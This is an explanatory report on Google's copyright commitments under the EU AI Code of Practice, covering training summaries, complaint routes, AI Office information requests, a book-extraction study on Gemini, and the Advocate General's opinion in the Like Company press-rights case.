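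The lab is wrong to list Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because Google names it in the Gemini 3 Pro summary as a member of that family. Google introduces the members with "such as", so it could argue that the summary also covers Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Readers can check this in each model's technical document, called a model card. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. DiffusionGemma may similarly belong to the Gemma 4 family, since it shares the size label "26B A4B" with one of that family's models.

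Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Imagen 4 Fast and Veo 3.1 carry the names of model generations that Google launched before August 2025. If the AI Office treats them as versions of those older models, Google has until August 2027 to comply. The lab said in August that it had left out models with the later deadline, so it evidently considers these three new. Its case looks strongest for the remaining models, which are Gemini Omni and four robotics models. Google might argue that the robotics models are not general-purpose, but that argument would be hard to make for Gemini Omni, whose name suggests a broad range of uses.

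Even a valid family summary can omit details a publisher needs. The Gemini 3 Pro summary covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash but gives only one launch date, November 2025, and one knowledge cut-off, with a note that Google may update models later. A newspaper that opted out in mid-2025 cannot tell from this whether the later models were trained on newer pages. The lab makes a similar criticism and notes that Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, often with important differences between them.

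### How to complain under Measure 1.5

Measure 1.5 commits Google to name a contact point for rightsholders, accept their complaints electronically and provide "easily accessible" information about both. To complain, rightsholders can start at *Frequently asked copyright questions* on Google's support site. The last question there is about general-purpose AI models under the Code, and its answer links to a web form for "concerns or inquiries" about Google's copyright commitment. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page also points to the complaints route, but it is meant for regulators and for companies that build on Google's models.

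The Code form is for complaints about Google's conduct, such as a crawler that ignores robots.txt or a lack of safeguards against copying. Requests to remove AI-generated content go through Google's separate copyright removal form, which a photographer should use if Gemini has reproduced one of their pictures.

A public help page probably meets the Code's minimum. But the link to the complaint form comes after five questions about other matters, mostly removal requests and American copyright procedure. Only someone who already knows about the Code is likely to recognise it. Google does not mention the form in either training summary, where a rightsholder checking on Gemini would be more likely to see it.

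Google has to act on a complaint only if it is precise and supported by evidence. It may also ignore complaints that are manifestly unfounded, or identical to one from the same rightsholder that it has already answered. Suppose that a newspaper has blocked GoogleOther, one of Google's general crawlers, from its archive. It could write:

> Our robots.txt file has blocked GoogleOther from /archive/ since 1 September 2026 (dated copies attached). Between 5 and 9 September, GoogleOther fetched 312 articles from that directory, using IP addresses in Google's published ranges (server logs attached). We own the copyright in these articles. We believe this breaches Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter. Please explain the visits, stop them, and confirm that Google will not use the copies for training.

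This complaint cites a specific commitment and includes evidence Google can compare with its own records and a request it can carry out. The newspaper can also quote Google's statement in the training summary that its common crawlers "obey robots.txt rules when crawling automatically". A complaint that Gemini's answers seem to reflect an exclusive story would be much weaker.

Google-Extended needs a different approach because it leaves no trace in server logs. The newspaper can use the form, which accepts inquiries, to send dated proof of its opt-out and ask whether Google excluded its pages from a named model. It could request a summary of the copyright policy at the same time. Google would be under less pressure to answer, though, because the newspaper would have no evidence of a breach.

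The Code requires a response within a "reasonable time", but neither it nor Google's help page specifies a number of days. The Code also does not require Google to publish how many complaints it receives or how it resolves them. Complainants may therefore want to keep dated copies of what they send, in case they need to show the AI Office that Google did not act.

The AI Office opened its own complaint tool in August 2026. Any person or company can use it, as Gao explains in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate channel, which also covers failings in the provider's copyright policy. A publisher that has built a product on Gemini may be able to use that channel.

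### The AI Office's first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as a change from the cooperative approach of the previous year. The AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw this change from their side.

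More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models.

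It is unclear whether Google received a copyright request. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Google did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Google had published summaries for two model families by then, which makes a request less likely, unless the AI Office shares the lab's view that other models need their own summaries. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the requests it describes concerned security incidents.

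A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that fines for breaching the AI Act itself can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts the rules, logs and opt-out records that a publisher keeps today could still support a case in the 2030s.

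## Paywalls and copied text: what the Like Company case shows

The two remaining measures cover Google's web crawling and Gemini's outputs. Measure 1.2 forbids Google's crawlers from bypassing paywalls or visiting recognised pirate sites. Measure 1.4 calls for safeguards against outputs that copy protected training content. The main evidence on this measure is unfavourable to Google. In 2025, researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce most of a Harry Potter novel. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that Gemini's answers about the news can also infringe publishers' rights. His opinion mainly concerned articles that Gemini fetches to answer a question, which neither measure clearly covers.

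### Paywalls and pirate sites

Under Measure 1.2, Google may not circumvent "effective technological measures", such as paywalls and subscriber logins, when it crawls the web for training. However, many newspapers let Googlebot read subscriber articles in full so that they appear in search results, and Google does not circumvent these measures by reading pages that the newspapers have opened to it. These newspapers have to block Google-Extended to keep those articles out of Gemini training.

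The duty on piracy is also narrow. Google must avoid a site only if, when its crawler visits, a court or public authority in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) already recognises the site as a persistent infringer on a commercial scale. Under the Code, an EU web page is to link to the official lists of these sites. A book publisher that finds its titles on an unlisted site has no grounds for complaint under Measure 1.2 until a court or authority acts, and a later ruling does not cover copies Google has already made.

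### Safeguards against copied text

The ban on infringing uses is the easier half of Measure 1.4. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids people from using its tools to violate others' rights, including intellectual property rights. This satisfies the Code, which does not specify how detailed the ban must be. For models under free and open-source licences, a warning in the documentation is enough.

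The other half commits Google to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop its models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. The commitment also covers models that Google supplies to other companies. Since Google promised safeguards rather than a perfect result, one copied passage is evidence of a breach but doesn't prove one.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They measured how much of the book the model reproduced, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* without the researchers having to bypass any safeguard.

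That result is far from typical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They mainly chose books they knew another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised. The other three models produced between 4% and 96% of the same Harry Potter book, but the researchers used different settings for each, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

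Gemini complied with a direct request, so for this book at least it is hard to call the safeguards appropriate, even if Google could argue that few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel and that a proportionate safeguard need not stop a determined researcher. It is less clear whether Google broke the Code, because the tests began about two weeks after Google said it would sign, and the AI Act gives Google until August 2027 to bring models as old as Gemini 2.5 Pro into compliance.

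Ahmed and colleagues told Google about their results on 9 September 2025, and Google DeepMind acknowledged the message. Three months later, their method still worked on some of the four systems. The tests came before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so they don't show how that model or its successors would respond.

Authors can run a similar check on their own books. The check works best in Google's developer service with grounding turned off, because text that Gemini has just fetched from the web is not evidence of memorisation. If Gemini reproduces long passages, the dated output and the matching pages would be good evidence for a complaint under Measure 1.5.

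### A Hungarian publisher's claim

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. It sued Google Ireland in a Budapest court over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024, first by Bard and then by Gemini. This all happened before the Code existed, so the case cannot settle whether Google has kept its commitments under it.

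Like Company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, not on copyright in the articles. This right lets publishers control how online services copy their publications and make them available to the public.

The example in the case is an article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user asked Gemini to summarise it. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, gave its measurements and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins. None of this was in the article. The measurements were also inconsistent, since a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep holds 1,875 cubic metres, not the 1,000 that Gemini gave.

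The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice four questions. Two are about whether training falls within the publisher's right to control copying and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The other two are about whether Gemini's answers copy press articles or make them available to the public.

### Training: inadmissible, but generally lawful

One of the Court's Advocates General may propose an answer before the judges decide such a case. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advised the Court to focus on the questions about Gemini's answers.

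He considers the training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, for two reasons. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers. If the Court agrees with the second reason, a newspaper that wants to challenge training will have to rely on copyright in its articles.

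The first reason is harder on publishers, because they can rarely find out what a model was trained on. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an AI-assisted article for IT professionals, Szpunar refers publishers with this problem to the training summary that the AI Act requires. But Google's summaries do not name any websites, so Like Company could not have used them to support its claim.

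Szpunar nevertheless discusses training for completeness. He thinks that training involves copying protected works, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. He disagrees with the scholars who doubt that the exception covers generative AI. He also finds that the "three-step test" does not require a narrower reading. Under that test, an exception must be limited to special cases and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

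Cornelißen reports that, in Szpunar's view, the exception's requirement of lawful access rules out using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and getting round technical protection. This is wider than Measure 1.2, which applies only to sites that an authority has already recognised as infringing. A book publisher might therefore have a claim in court even if it has no grounds for complaint under the Code.

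According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out and specifically mentions Google-Extended. He would even accept a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. If such a reservation fails the Code's own test for opt-out methods, Google could ignore it without breaking the Code but still lose the protection of the exception.

His acceptance of Google-Extended also strengthens publishers' case against Google's use of opted-out pages to train its Search AI.

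Szpunar also considers whether EU law can protect works against training done outside the EU. That dispute is behind Recital 106 and possibly Kent Walker's objection to the Code. His answer is not in the Court's press release, but publishers whose cases depend on it can consult part IV.B.2(a) of the opinion. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. He considers that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without breaching the principle that such rights are territorial, so location is less of an obstacle there than it is for training.

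### When an answer infringes

Fetching an article to answer a question is an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. The right protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it, because the EU created it to protect publishers' investment, not to give them a monopoly on news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Advocate General's opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether Gemini has unlawfully copied an article depends on how it got access and how closely its answer follows the text.

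Access is unlawful if the chatbot bypasses an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall or a block on scraping. A robots.txt file probably doesn't count as such a barrier by itself, since it is only a request that crawlers can ignore.

An answer follows an article too closely if it keeps so much of the article's form of expression that readers recognise it and no longer need the original. As Rijo points out, changing the words does not always prevent this.

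Suppose a newspaper publishes a free, 1,000-word account of a council's decision to close a swimming pool. Gemini can report the vote, the date and the reasons. If it retells the piece scene by scene, with the reporter's comparisons and most of the detail, it may infringe copyright even though it has changed many of the words. If the piece were behind a paywall and Gemini bypassed it, even a two-line answer could involve unlawful copying.

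Gemini also makes an article available to the public if its answers on the article's subject systematically reproduce the article's form of expression to that degree. Google is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Google's safeguards would therefore matter in court as well as under the Code.

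In Szpunar's view, Like Company's own example does not appear to pass this test. The article had no paywall, and much of Gemini's answer was invented. This right does not protect a publisher against false summaries under its name, though the publisher may reasonably feel that they do more harm than accurate ones.

### How Google could keep the Code and still infringe

Measure 1.4 covers text that a model reproduces from its training, whereas the case is mainly about text that Gemini fetches when someone asks a question. The results under the Code and under EU law can therefore differ:

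| Situation | Under the Code | Under EU law, if the Court follows Szpunar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini recites much of a copyrighted book from its training | Breach of Measure 1.4 if the safeguards were inadequate | Probably infringes copyright |
| Gemini fetches a free article and retells it closely | Outside Measure 1.4 | Can infringe the press publishers' right |
| Gemini fetches a free article and reports only the facts | Outside Measure 1.4 | No infringement |
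| Gemini gets round a paywall to fetch an article for an answer | Probably outside Measure 1.2, which concerns crawling for training | Can infringe, even if the answer gives only facts |
| Google has no safeguards, but Gemini has not copied anything | Breach of Measure 1.4 | No infringing output |

A publisher that finds its article in one of Gemini's answers should first work out where the text came from. If the answer links to the article, or the article is newer than the model's training data, Gemini probably fetched it, and the publisher would have to rely on the press publishers' right. If the article is old and appears with grounding turned off, the text probably came from the training data, and Measure 1.4 is the relevant commitment.

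The law on memorised text is also unsettled. Ahmed and colleagues cite *GEMA v OpenAI*, in which a German court found that both the text a model produces and the copy stored inside it can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when their study appeared in January 2026.

### Reactions to the opinion

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google. That is true of the part about Gemini's answers, where Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. He took a similar position on 19 November in a case about a Belgian law that Google's subsidiaries, among others, are contesting. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026), a platform needs the publisher's permission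 to reuse an article that is already online.

Google did well on training, because Szpunar's view of the text and data mining exception is close to the company's own. He also treats facts as outside copyright, which leaves Gemini free to summarise most news.

That freedom worries publishers. They argue that chatbots use their articles without permission or payment, and that readers who get a summary no longer visit the site. A site like balatonkornyeke.hu, which depends on advertising, can lose as much traffic to an answer that gives only the facts as to one that copies the prose.

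The right to refuse may also be less useful to publishers than it seems. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The British and EU competition cases instead start from the concern that publishers depend too heavily on Google Search to refuse.

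The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already urged the Court to be cautious because the facts the Hungarian court supplied were "murky". The dolphin summary supports that criticism because it is a weak example for deciding when an accurate answer copies too much.

The opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow such advice. They began deliberating in November, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists no judgment after the opinion. Once the Court rules, the Hungarian court will apply the ruling to Like Company's claim, and courts in other member states will have to follow it in similar cases. If the judges also find the training questions inadmissible, they will leave open whether EU law applies to training done abroad.
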